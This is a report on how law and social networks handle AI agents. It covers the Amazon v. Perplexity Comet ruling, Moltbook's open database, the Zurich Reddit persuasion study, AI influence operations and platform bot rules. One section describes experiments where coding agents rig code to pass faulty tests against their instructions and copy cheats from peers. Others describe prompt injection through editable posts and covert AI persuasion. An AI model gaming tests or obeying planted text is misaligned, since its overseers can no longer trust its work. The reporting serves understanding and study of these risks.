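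The ban on unauthorized access may not cover pages that anyone can open without a password, an issue raised in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and it sued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order protecting hiQ's access. Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a repost of Kerr's article, quotes the court's finding of a "serious question" about whether the ban applies to such pages. That finding doesn't help an agent inside a customer's account, which is behind a password. hiQ also eventually lost the case. Ropes & Gray recount that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

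*Power Ventures* was therefore the precedent Amazon needed. In that case, a company entered password-protected accounts with the users' consent after the platform had told it to stop.

### Amazon sues over Comet

Comet is an ordinary browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it as usual. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. Amazon's computers exchange data only with the customer's computer, even though the instructions for each click come from Perplexity.

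Amazon's terms required AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not enter the store. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31 and sued on November 4, according to HaystackID, a legal-technology company. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* quotes the complaint, which alleged that Comet sent the same browser identifier as Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

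Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. The order is meant to prevent harm while the case continues and doesn't decide the outcome. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She relied on *Power Ventures*, though Wilson Sonsini notes that she considered the question close. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity's AI agents from Amazon's systems and prohibited the company from opening or using Amazon accounts to get them in. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

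The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had paused it until the appeal was over.

At the hearing in June, the three appeals judges seemed unsure which comparison to use. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. That comparison is close to the safe deposit box analogy in *Power Ventures* and would have favoured Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

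### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The panel unanimously threw out the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith's opinion is based on the question of who "accesses" Amazon, so the panel did not have to decide whose authorization counted.

Smith started from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's computers don't connect to Amazon's, so the company had not entered directly. The panel then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the panel understood to mean a person or a company. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user accesses Amazon using that tool, and Perplexity does not enter just by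 receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, which Congress probably did not intend.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. But the panel held that a court must still identify who accesses the computer or causes the access, and concluded that it was the user.

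But a direct connection can't be the whole test. A criminal who breaks into a bank's computers through a stranger's hijacked laptop is still the intruder, even if the criminal never connects to the bank directly. Comet's user, unlike the laptop's owner, asked for the visit. By the same logic, if planted text hijacks Comet and makes it open an account, the person who planted the text looks more like the intruder than the user does.

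### How the panel got around *Power Ventures*

The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Smith noted that most of that decision dealt with authorization. The court in that case had largely assumed that Power accessed Facebook, which was easy to do because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. An earlier post on Eric Goldman's blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), adds that Power copied users' information into a competing service and used their contacts to market itself, while a Comet user is only shopping.

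The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court found that a browser extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more, since it clicks and can buy things. The panel therefore placed Comet between the two cases and treated the path of the data as decisive.

Smith limited the result to these facts, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He explained that courts had almost no precedent on who is responsible for an agent's actions, and that cases about older technology fit poorly. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the panel expressly declined to say whether a maker with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the website. The panel also did not decide the questions of the $5,000 loss and authorization.

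Amazon's case was also weak on the other requirements for an injunction. Amazon argued that the Assistant might make shopping on its site worse by not choosing the best product or price. The panel found this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. HaystackID reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the cybersecurity risks it alleged. This finding concerns the evidence in one case from early 2026, so it doesn't show that logged-in agents are safe. Another website could bring better evidence, such as proof that a hijacked agent had placed orders.

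On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Amazon argued the panel had reviewed Chesney's order under the wrong standard and warned that the ruling could "occupy the field" where little case law exists. The court refused on September 10, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). The case went back to Chesney's court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims with a fuller record.

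### Who should control the visit?

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity controls the agent. The customer asks for a kettle, but Perplexity's servers direct every step toward buying it. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. A person hired by Perplexity to log in and shop for the customer would plainly have accessed Amazon, and Amazon doesn't think Perplexity should escape responsibility by using software to do the same job.

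Amazon also says a website must be able to set conditions for agents. In its rehearing petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it describes agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive". Researchers have documented attacks and mistakes that make this concern reasonable, though Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude agents.

Perplexity's stronger argument is about the customer, who already has the right to see the account and place the order. The company told the court in its opening brief, described by Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), that the agent does nothing different from a person visiting the same site in a browser. Perplexity also compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address and card details at checkout, but that comparison is weak because autofill doesn't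 choose what to buy.

The digital-rights group EFF filed a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Those who joined it included Mozilla, which makes its own browser, and EleutherAI, an AI research group. The panel credited the brief with the clearest description of how the system worked. EFF also argues that large companies often use the CFAA to bully developers who make tools for using websites in new ways, and that even the threat of a federal hacking claim can matter to someone without Perplexity's money.

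The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, were concerned about journalists and researchers, some of whom study social networks with browser extensions and scrapers that volunteers allow into their accounts. If a platform could make this a hacking offence by sending a letter, it could stop research into its own conduct. The ruling only partly protects this work, because entering accounts from the researchers' own server still looks a lot like what Power Ventures did.

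These groups have the better argument about the CFAA, which is poorly suited to deciding who may help a customer shop. But their case for user control does not depend on agents being hard to recognize, because a law could protect a customer's choice of agent and still require the agent to identify itself. HaystackID notes that the panel did not resolve the dispute over Comet's identifier because it no longer affected the result. The ruling therefore gives makers no new reason to have their agents sign requests.

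### Agents that work differently from Comet

OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse use browsers that run in their makers' clouds. The maker's computer connects to the website, so the makers can't rely on the fact that most helped Comet, which was that the connection came from the user's computer. The law firm Cooley expects agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer to carry more legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises makers to avoid connecting to websites directly altogether.

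Meta could argue that a cloud browser is just a computer the customer borrows. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, brings up the *Cablevision* case, in which a court held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings stored on its machines. That was a copyright case, so Meta could use it only as an analogy. If a court decided that Meta was the one entering Amazon, the facts would be close to *Power Ventures*, because customers agreed, Amazon told Meta to stay out and Meta refused. Amazon probably has a stronger CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

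Makers therefore have an incentive to reduce their legal risk by moving agents onto customers' own computers, where websites have the most trouble recognizing them.

An agent that acts unprompted for weeks raises a different problem. Suppose a customer tells an agent in January to keep the house stocked with coffee, and by March it is logging in at night, comparing brands and placing orders without any new message. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The coffee agent is more independent than that, but the customer did ask for the orders, so a court would probably still treat the customer as the person accessing the site.

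Liability is harder to assign if the agent decides that coffee is cheaper elsewhere and logs in to an account the customer never mentioned. The CFAA covers only intentional access. The customer didn't intend this visit, the agent can't violate the statute if it is only a tool, and the maker may not have known about the visit. It's possible that nobody has violated the CFAA, even if the website has suffered a loss. Hinderaker anticipated this gap in the remark about intent. A court might fill it by looking at how much control the maker kept. A company that runs and schedules the agent from its own servers would then be more exposed than the developers of OpenClaw, who don't control copies on other people's machines.

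In the third variant, the agent opened its own account, so it cannot rely on an existing customer's permission. Under the panel's reasoning, the person who set the agent to work would probably be the one accessing the site, at least if the agent ran on that person's computer. The case would then depend on whether that person was authorized. If the website lets anyone register, the first sign-up may violate its terms without being a hacking offence, because *Power Ventures* requires more than a breach of terms. But if the website closes the account and tells the person to stay away, and the agent then registers under another name, the person has ignored a direct revocation of permission, much as Power did.

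The website still has to find that person, and a court can do little until someone connects the account to its operator.

### What a website can still do

After the August ruling, Amazon can still block Comet when it detects the agent, ask for another login or close an account. But it lost an order that would have required Perplexity to keep Comet out. Websites also have other legal claims, some of which haven't been tested against agents.

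| Option | Whom it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the terms of service | Users who accepted the terms, and the maker if it accepted them too | Proving a breach and a real loss |
| Claim interference with contract | A maker that knowingly leads customers to break the terms | Showing that the maker caused a breach and harm |
| Claim trespass to chattels | Whoever sends the traffic | Showing harm to the computer system, at least in California |
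| Claim circumvention under copyright law | Someone who bypasses a barrier protecting copyrighted material | Fits copying better than shopping |
| Block the agent or close the account | Any agent or account the site identifies | Missed agents and wrongly blocked customers |

The panel left contract claims available, writing in a footnote that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms of service. A ban like eBay's therefore still has legal force. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to name automated agents in their terms and make sure customers clearly agree to those terms. It also recommends keeping records of warnings, blocks and attempts to evade them.

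A website's terms can apply to an agent-run account even if no person read them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. A website could therefore argue that whoever deployed the agent accepted the terms when the agent ticked the box agreeing to them.

hiQ's defeat shows that contract claims can work against a company that scrapes in bulk. They work less well against a delegated agent's maker, which may never have agreed to the site's terms, or against a customer who used an agent to buy a kettle. The shop got paid for the kettle, so its loss from that order may be close to zero. A court could order the customer to stop, but bringing thousands of such cases would cost far more than closing the accounts.

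Goldman points to an older case that may be more useful to websites, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman interprets them, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Amazon might therefore win against an agent's maker without relying on the CFAA if it can show that the maker actively helped customers evade its blocks.

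European websites can rely on contracts too. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a Dutch price-comparison and booking site that collected Ryanair's fares automatically. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to accept terms that banned such collection for commercial purposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if neither copyright nor the EU database right protects a company's data, EU database law doesn't stop the company from setting such limits by contract, subject to national contract law. The case involved a commercial scraper, so it doesn't settle whether an airline may forbid a passenger's own agent from changing a flight.

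Because the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who enters the site, websites have more reason to take legal action against users. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, warned that platforms could send customers legal demands or sue them, as the record industry once did with people who shared music. Goldman also warns that if websites put more contractual barriers in front of everyday tasks, people could become liable without knowing that a rule existed.

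A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer would be hard to win. The customer has a valid password and uses the agent to reach a part of the site they could open by hand, so it's hard to see what access barrier they have bypassed under *Van Buren*. Breaking the terms of service isn't enough under *Power Ventures* either. The risk is greater for someone who sends an agent back in after the website has closed their account and clearly warned them.

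Proof could be a problem in any case against a user. The website has a log of requests from the user's browser, but the user's instructions and the agent's record of its steps may be on servers run by the agent's maker. HaystackID points out that a website that sues only the user may need a subpoena to get the maker's records, and the maker may have deleted them by then. Without those records, a shop could struggle to prove that an agent placed an order.

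## What happens when AI agents join social networks?

In the dispute over Comet, customers used an agent to access their own accounts. On a social network, an agent can also run its own account. The agent's mistakes and deceptions then mostly affect other users, who never chose to deal with an agent and may not know they are talking to one.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called "submolts", while people mainly watch. An agent signs up through an API and receives a key that serves as its password. A person can then use a separate token to claim ownership of the agent.

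Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, traces those accounts to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script because the site didn't limit the rate of sign-ups. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could write a post and submit it as an agent.

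Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that agents there were discussing how to speak privately. A model may have come up with that topic, or an owner may have asked for it.

Most of the agents registered on Moltbook were silent at first. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the first three and a half days, all written by 6,159 agents. The agents responded quickly, with a median of 24 seconds before a post's first comment, but they rarely conversed, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks.

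About a third of the messages (34.1%) were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of everything on the site. Two of the seven advertised a joke cryptocurrency. Another, which appeared 1,521 times, offered fellow AIs a way to make money and mentioned the owner's wallet. Its author was targeting AIs that might be able to spend their owners' money. A few owners with scripts could have produced most of this spam.

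The one-way pattern lasted beyond those first days, when newcomers were still experimenting. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) covers the site through July 31, when it had 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments. One-way exchanges still dominated, and Reddit had substantially more back-and-forth.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts the malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and profiles two dedicated spam campaigns, though the number of classes doesn't show how common the activity is. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Manik that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. Many of those posts were probably harmless, such as suggestions to try a tool, but an agent that acts on them is also exposed to prompt injection.

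### An open database, and Meta's terms

On January 31, Wiz's researchers found a key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. The key gave access to the site's entire database because nobody had switched on the rules that limit what each visitor can see. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The database held the keys to all 1.5 million agent accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of those conversations, agents had shared working credentials for other services, including OpenAI's. Visitors could also edit any post. Moltbook fixed the flaws in stages, within about three hours of Wiz's first message. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed OpenClaw control pages, discovered the same fault independently.

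A badly configured database would expose email addresses on any network. Being able to edit posts was more dangerous on Moltbook than on other networks because agents were reading them. An attacker could have put hostile instructions into a popular post and waited for thousands of agents to load it, including some that had access to their owners' email and files.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired its two founders. Meta said the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (Fortune, 2026). Within days the site had new terms, which state that "you are solely responsible for your AI agents" (Gizmodo, *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*), whether the agents "act autonomously or otherwise" (AIChief, *Moltbook's New AI Rules*). The terms also set a minimum age of 13 for users and, according to Digital Today, disclaim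 any guarantee that AI-generated content is reliable.

The Ninth Circuit left open what happens when an agent does something its owner never asked for. Moltbook's terms address this only for its own site, where an owner can't answer Moltbook's complaint by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the terms are a contract with the site, so they don't by themselves give a remedy to anyone else the agent defrauds. They also do little unless Moltbook can find the owner and link all of that owner's agents, because an owner with 88 agents who loses one can otherwise keep using the other 87.

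### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike Moltbook's members, AI accounts on other networks may not present themselves as agents. In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million people, without telling anyone there. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

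According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the study, software picked out new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply. Language models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over roughly four months.

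| Reply | What the model had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from past activity | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
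| Human baseline | | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments were much more persuasive than the human ones, and the personalized replies did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. Personalization added almost nothing to the replies' persuasiveness, which is evidence against the fear that agents will persuade people mainly by profiling them. The researchers used models from 2024, so current ones might be more persuasive.

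The size of the effect is uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers discarded posts that users later deleted. If people who delete a post rarely award a delta first, this raised the AI's score, and the comparison with humans is fair only if the baseline also leaves out deleted posts. A delta also records only what someone wrote that day, in a forum for people willing to reconsider, so it doesn't prove a lasting change of mind. A controlled 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which the team cites, provides better evidence of lasting change. It found that conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

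The researchers report that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments. But they didn't include a group that saw the same comments labeled as AI-written, so the results don't show how much of the persuasion depended on concealment.

The main ethical objection was that the forum's users had not consented (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Personalizing the replies also meant guessing the ethnicity and politics of people who didn't know they were in a study. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, according to Live Science. The university stood by its ethics committee's approval but gave the principal investigator a warning and said the researchers would not publish the results.

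The team defended secrecy on scientific grounds because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which it described as a weakness of earlier studies. This is a real problem for research on persuasion, but it doesn't justify putting the burden on the forum's users, who had no chance to decline because the team planned to tell them only afterward.

### Malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, is about thousands of accounts working together, which can reach more people than one persuasive account can. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to the reactions they get. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

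The harm they describe most fully is false consensus. Suppose a town is arguing about a bus lane, and over several weeks 40 accounts with different names, ages and writing styles each explain why they have reluctantly turned against it. A reader who takes them for 40 neighbours will reasonably give their views some weight, since independent judgments are better evidence than one judgment repeated. But if one operator runs all 40 accounts, the reader has heard from only one person. Older botnets could post the same slogan from 40 accounts, but detectors could catch them because the accounts behaved too much alike.

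Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and they call their account of the harms to democracy "conditional claims".

| Claim | Evidence in the article |
|---|---|
| Language models can change people's beliefs | Shown in laboratory settings |
| Political campaigns involve AI-made content | Deepfakes appeared in 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States |
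| Propagandists write for AI training data | Analysis of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, suggests so |
| One operator can run thousands of personas that adapt in real time | Forecast |
| Swarms can run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages | Forecast |
| False consensus will shift opinion, or wear down trust in elections and courts | Forecast, depending on how platforms and governments respond |

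Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example gives some reason to doubt the forecasts. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large influence operation on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI can remove the limits of cost and speed that held it back. This is plausible for cost, but cheaper posts don't automatically reach more people, and limited reach seems to have been a large part of the operation's problem in 2016.

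### What influence campaigns have achieved with AI

Recent campaigns have had the same trouble reaching people through fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The same operators did better with seven invented journalists, under whose names they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers.

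The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

OpenAI rates covert influence campaigns on a six-point scale of how far they spread. It put the Russian operation at 5, the Iranian articles at 4 and the Iranian comments at 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Of the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI described another Russian campaign, which it first noticed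 through AI-written posts. That campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

This record makes the swarm forecasts look less urgent but doesn't refute them. OpenAI sees only operators who use its models and reports only those it catches, and a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be hard to catch. The October campaigns also weren't swarms. OpenAI says they closely resembled influence operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Nobody has yet documented a large swarm of adapting agents moving opinion on a public network, or shown that one would fail.

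### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents on a network also read one another's posts and may pick up bad habits from them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its code to pass the faulty test.

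When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated.

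Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12%.

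The effect varied widely by task and model. On a second problem, which accounted for a third of the submissions in the network experiment, no agent cheated. When shown a teammate's accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result may not hold in other settings. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

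These networks differ from a public one in ways that probably made copying more likely. All 256 agents ran on the same model and worked on the same problem, and cheating was the only way to pass the test. Each agent could also see its neighbours' work in every round. Moltbook has no shared task, and in its first days the typical agent had replied to just one other. But an agent can read a post without replying, so a popular post can influence many agents that never answer it. Upvotes on a public network might also affect agents the way the "accepted" label did. Vaid's results are strong evidence about teams of coding agents but only suggestive about social networks.

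### What agent accounts could be good for

Researchers have studied the benefits of agent accounts less than the harms. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could help people take part in public debate despite a language barrier or a lack of time, if the tools disclose that they are AI and don't impersonate anyone, but they present this only as a possibility. For example, a tenant who speaks little English could use such a tool to follow a neighbourhood group and reply to it. The tool would be a delegated agent working in the tenant's own account, so it wouldn't need a separate one.

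An alert service needs an account to post, for example, flood warnings or train cancellations, and its followers would know what they had signed up for. It has no reason to send private messages or join arguments, so a network could block both without impairing the service. A declared assistant that answers only when someone addresses it needs a little more freedom, since it has to read the conversation and reply.

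Agents could also help moderators, who face more posts than they can read. Vaid's reviewer was very good at spotting cheats, and warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. But cheating on a test is clearly defined, and moderators often have to judge less clear cases, such as whether a remark is a joke or a threat. The reviewer's results also suggest that a moderating agent should remove bad material instead of only marking it, at least where other agents will read it.

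Research is another use. Holtz collected the Moltbook data through a registered account that never posted or commented. Like the alerts and the moderation, this still works if the account is labeled.

### Concealment, numbers and the agents themselves

The harms in these cases have different causes, and a restriction that deals with one can miss the others completely.

| Cause of the harm | Cases | Restriction that fits | What it would miss |
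|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The Zurich comments; Iran's invented journalists | Labels on AI accounts; a ban on posing as a person | Openly labelled spam |
| Numbers | Moltbook's duplicate messages; false consensus | Limits on accounts and posts per person | A single persuasive account |
| The agent's own behaviour | Copied cheating; obeying planted text; sharing credentials | Limits on what an agent may read and do; human approval | People who post AI-written text by hand |

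Labelling the AI accounts would have changed the Zurich experiment more than limiting their number, because each comment could persuade readers on its own. On Moltbook, labels would have changed nothing, since every account already claimed to be an agent, but a cap of five agents per owner would have cut 1.5 million accounts to at most 85,000. Faking a consensus depends on both hiding that the accounts are agents and having many of them. Forty labelled accounts can still flood a discussion, though readers would be less likely to mistake them for 40 people. A cap per person would help more, if the network can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

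A ban on all agent-run accounts would mainly remove the alert services and declared assistants, whose operators have no reason to hide. The people behind the worst cases were already breaking rules. Reddit's user agreement prohibited what the Zurich team did. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. A ban that covered only agents acting without human review would not have applied to the Zurich accounts, because a researcher reviewed every comment.

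## How do social networks limit AI agents?

Social networks restrict AI agents mainly with account rules, which cover who or what may operate an account. They also have content rules, which cover how someone made a post. Press reports often confuse the two. If a person pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a comment, only a content rule applies. If an agent posts flood warnings that a weather agency's staff wrote, only an account rule applies.

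The table lists the main restrictions, roughly from strictest to loosest, with one network that uses each. The wording for X comes from its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, and its developer guidelines.

| Restriction | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No agent accounts | LinkedIn | One account per member, in the member's real name, and no unauthorized bots |
| Posting only through an approved interface | X | No "scripting the X website" |
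| A named human owner | X | A bot "must be associated with a human-managed account" |
| A visible label | Reddit | Permitted automated accounts carry an "App" label |
| Reduced reach | Instagram | Fewer recommendations for AI-generated people without a label |
| Rate limits | X | "Max 1 reply per interaction" |
| A separate network | Moltbook | Agents post, and owners are "solely responsible" for them |

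### LinkedIn's ban

LinkedIn's user agreement does not allow agent-run accounts, even labelled ones. Recruiters and employers rely on each profile belonging to a real person with the career it describes, so LinkedIn has a better reason than most networks to refuse AI personas.

The ban on unauthorized automation also covers an agent that answers messages in a user's own account on the user's behalf. The reason for refusing personas is weaker in this case because the name and career are real, but recipients may still believe that the user wrote the messages.

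### Approved interfaces and human owners

X allows automation through its API but may permanently suspend an account that automates the website itself. An agent like Comet, which clicks buttons in the user's browser, therefore breaks X's rules by posting for the user, even if the user dictated every word.

A developer who uses X's API can get a scoped token for a user's account, but X warns that this token "does not by itself constitute sufficient consent" to automated actions. The developer must also describe those actions to the user, get express consent and stop when the user asks. These conditions suit delegated agents well because they separate access to an account from permission to act in it.

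X offers developers a type of bot account for agents that has no password or login. The developer controls it with a revocable key, and each project gets one bot by default. The bot's profile carries the label "Automated by @owner", which names the account that owns the software. The key lets the bot read posts, upload media and exchange private messages, but not publish posts. Such a bot could answer a shop's customers privately but couldn't spam public discussions.

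X requires bots that post publicly to display an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile and link to a human-managed account. An AI bot that writes replies also needs X's written approval in advance. The link gives X someone to hold responsible, but the human-managed account may use a false name, so the link does not always identify the owner.

Reddit also announced further limits on its public API in August 2026 and told makers of third-party apps to move to its own Developer Platform, according to The Next Web (2026). Approved interfaces also let a network decide whose software may compete with its own. For example, every outside AI reply bot needs approval from X, which has its own AI assistant, Grok.

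### Labels that depend on honesty

Reddit announced its "App" label on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Chief executive Steve Huffman told users the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not a person" (Social Media Today).

Bluesky and Mastodon rely more on their users' cooperation. Bluesky lets an account label itself as a bot, and its developer guidance asks bots to interact only with people who have tagged them. Other groups can run labelling services on Bluesky, so a user can subscribe to one that flags undeclared bots. Mastodon has a profile setting for automated accounts, but each of its many independently run servers sets its own rules. If one server bans a bot, the bot's operator can move to another server or start one, although other servers can then refuse to connect to that server.

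Bot labels are most useful when readers can also infer something from a missing label. If only honest operators label their bots, a reader can trust the label but can't assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person. Facebook tried the opposite approach in July 2026 with a badge for real people, based on selfies, as Smith reported in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (2026). Many people will never apply for the badge, so readers can't assume that an account without one is a bot.

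### Reduced reach and labels on AI content

Instagram announced on August 31, 2026 that it would recommend accounts featuring an AI-generated person less often unless they use the label "AI-generated profile" (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). Users had complained that people they followed turned out not to exist.

This rule concerns the person in the pictures, regardless of who operates the account. A marketing team that runs an invented fashion model's account by hand therefore needs the label, while an agent can post real photographs of mountains without it. Instagram's terms of use separately forbid creating accounts automatically without permission.

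Reducing the reach of unlabelled AI personas gives operators a reason to label them only if hiding would lose them more of their audience than the label would. Suppose Instagram catches 30% of unlabelled personas and halves their audience. An operator who hides then expects to lose 15% of the audience. If the label would drive away 25%, the operator is still better off hiding. Instagram can change this by catching more personas or penalizing them more heavily, but either would also do more harm to real people it misclassifies as AI.

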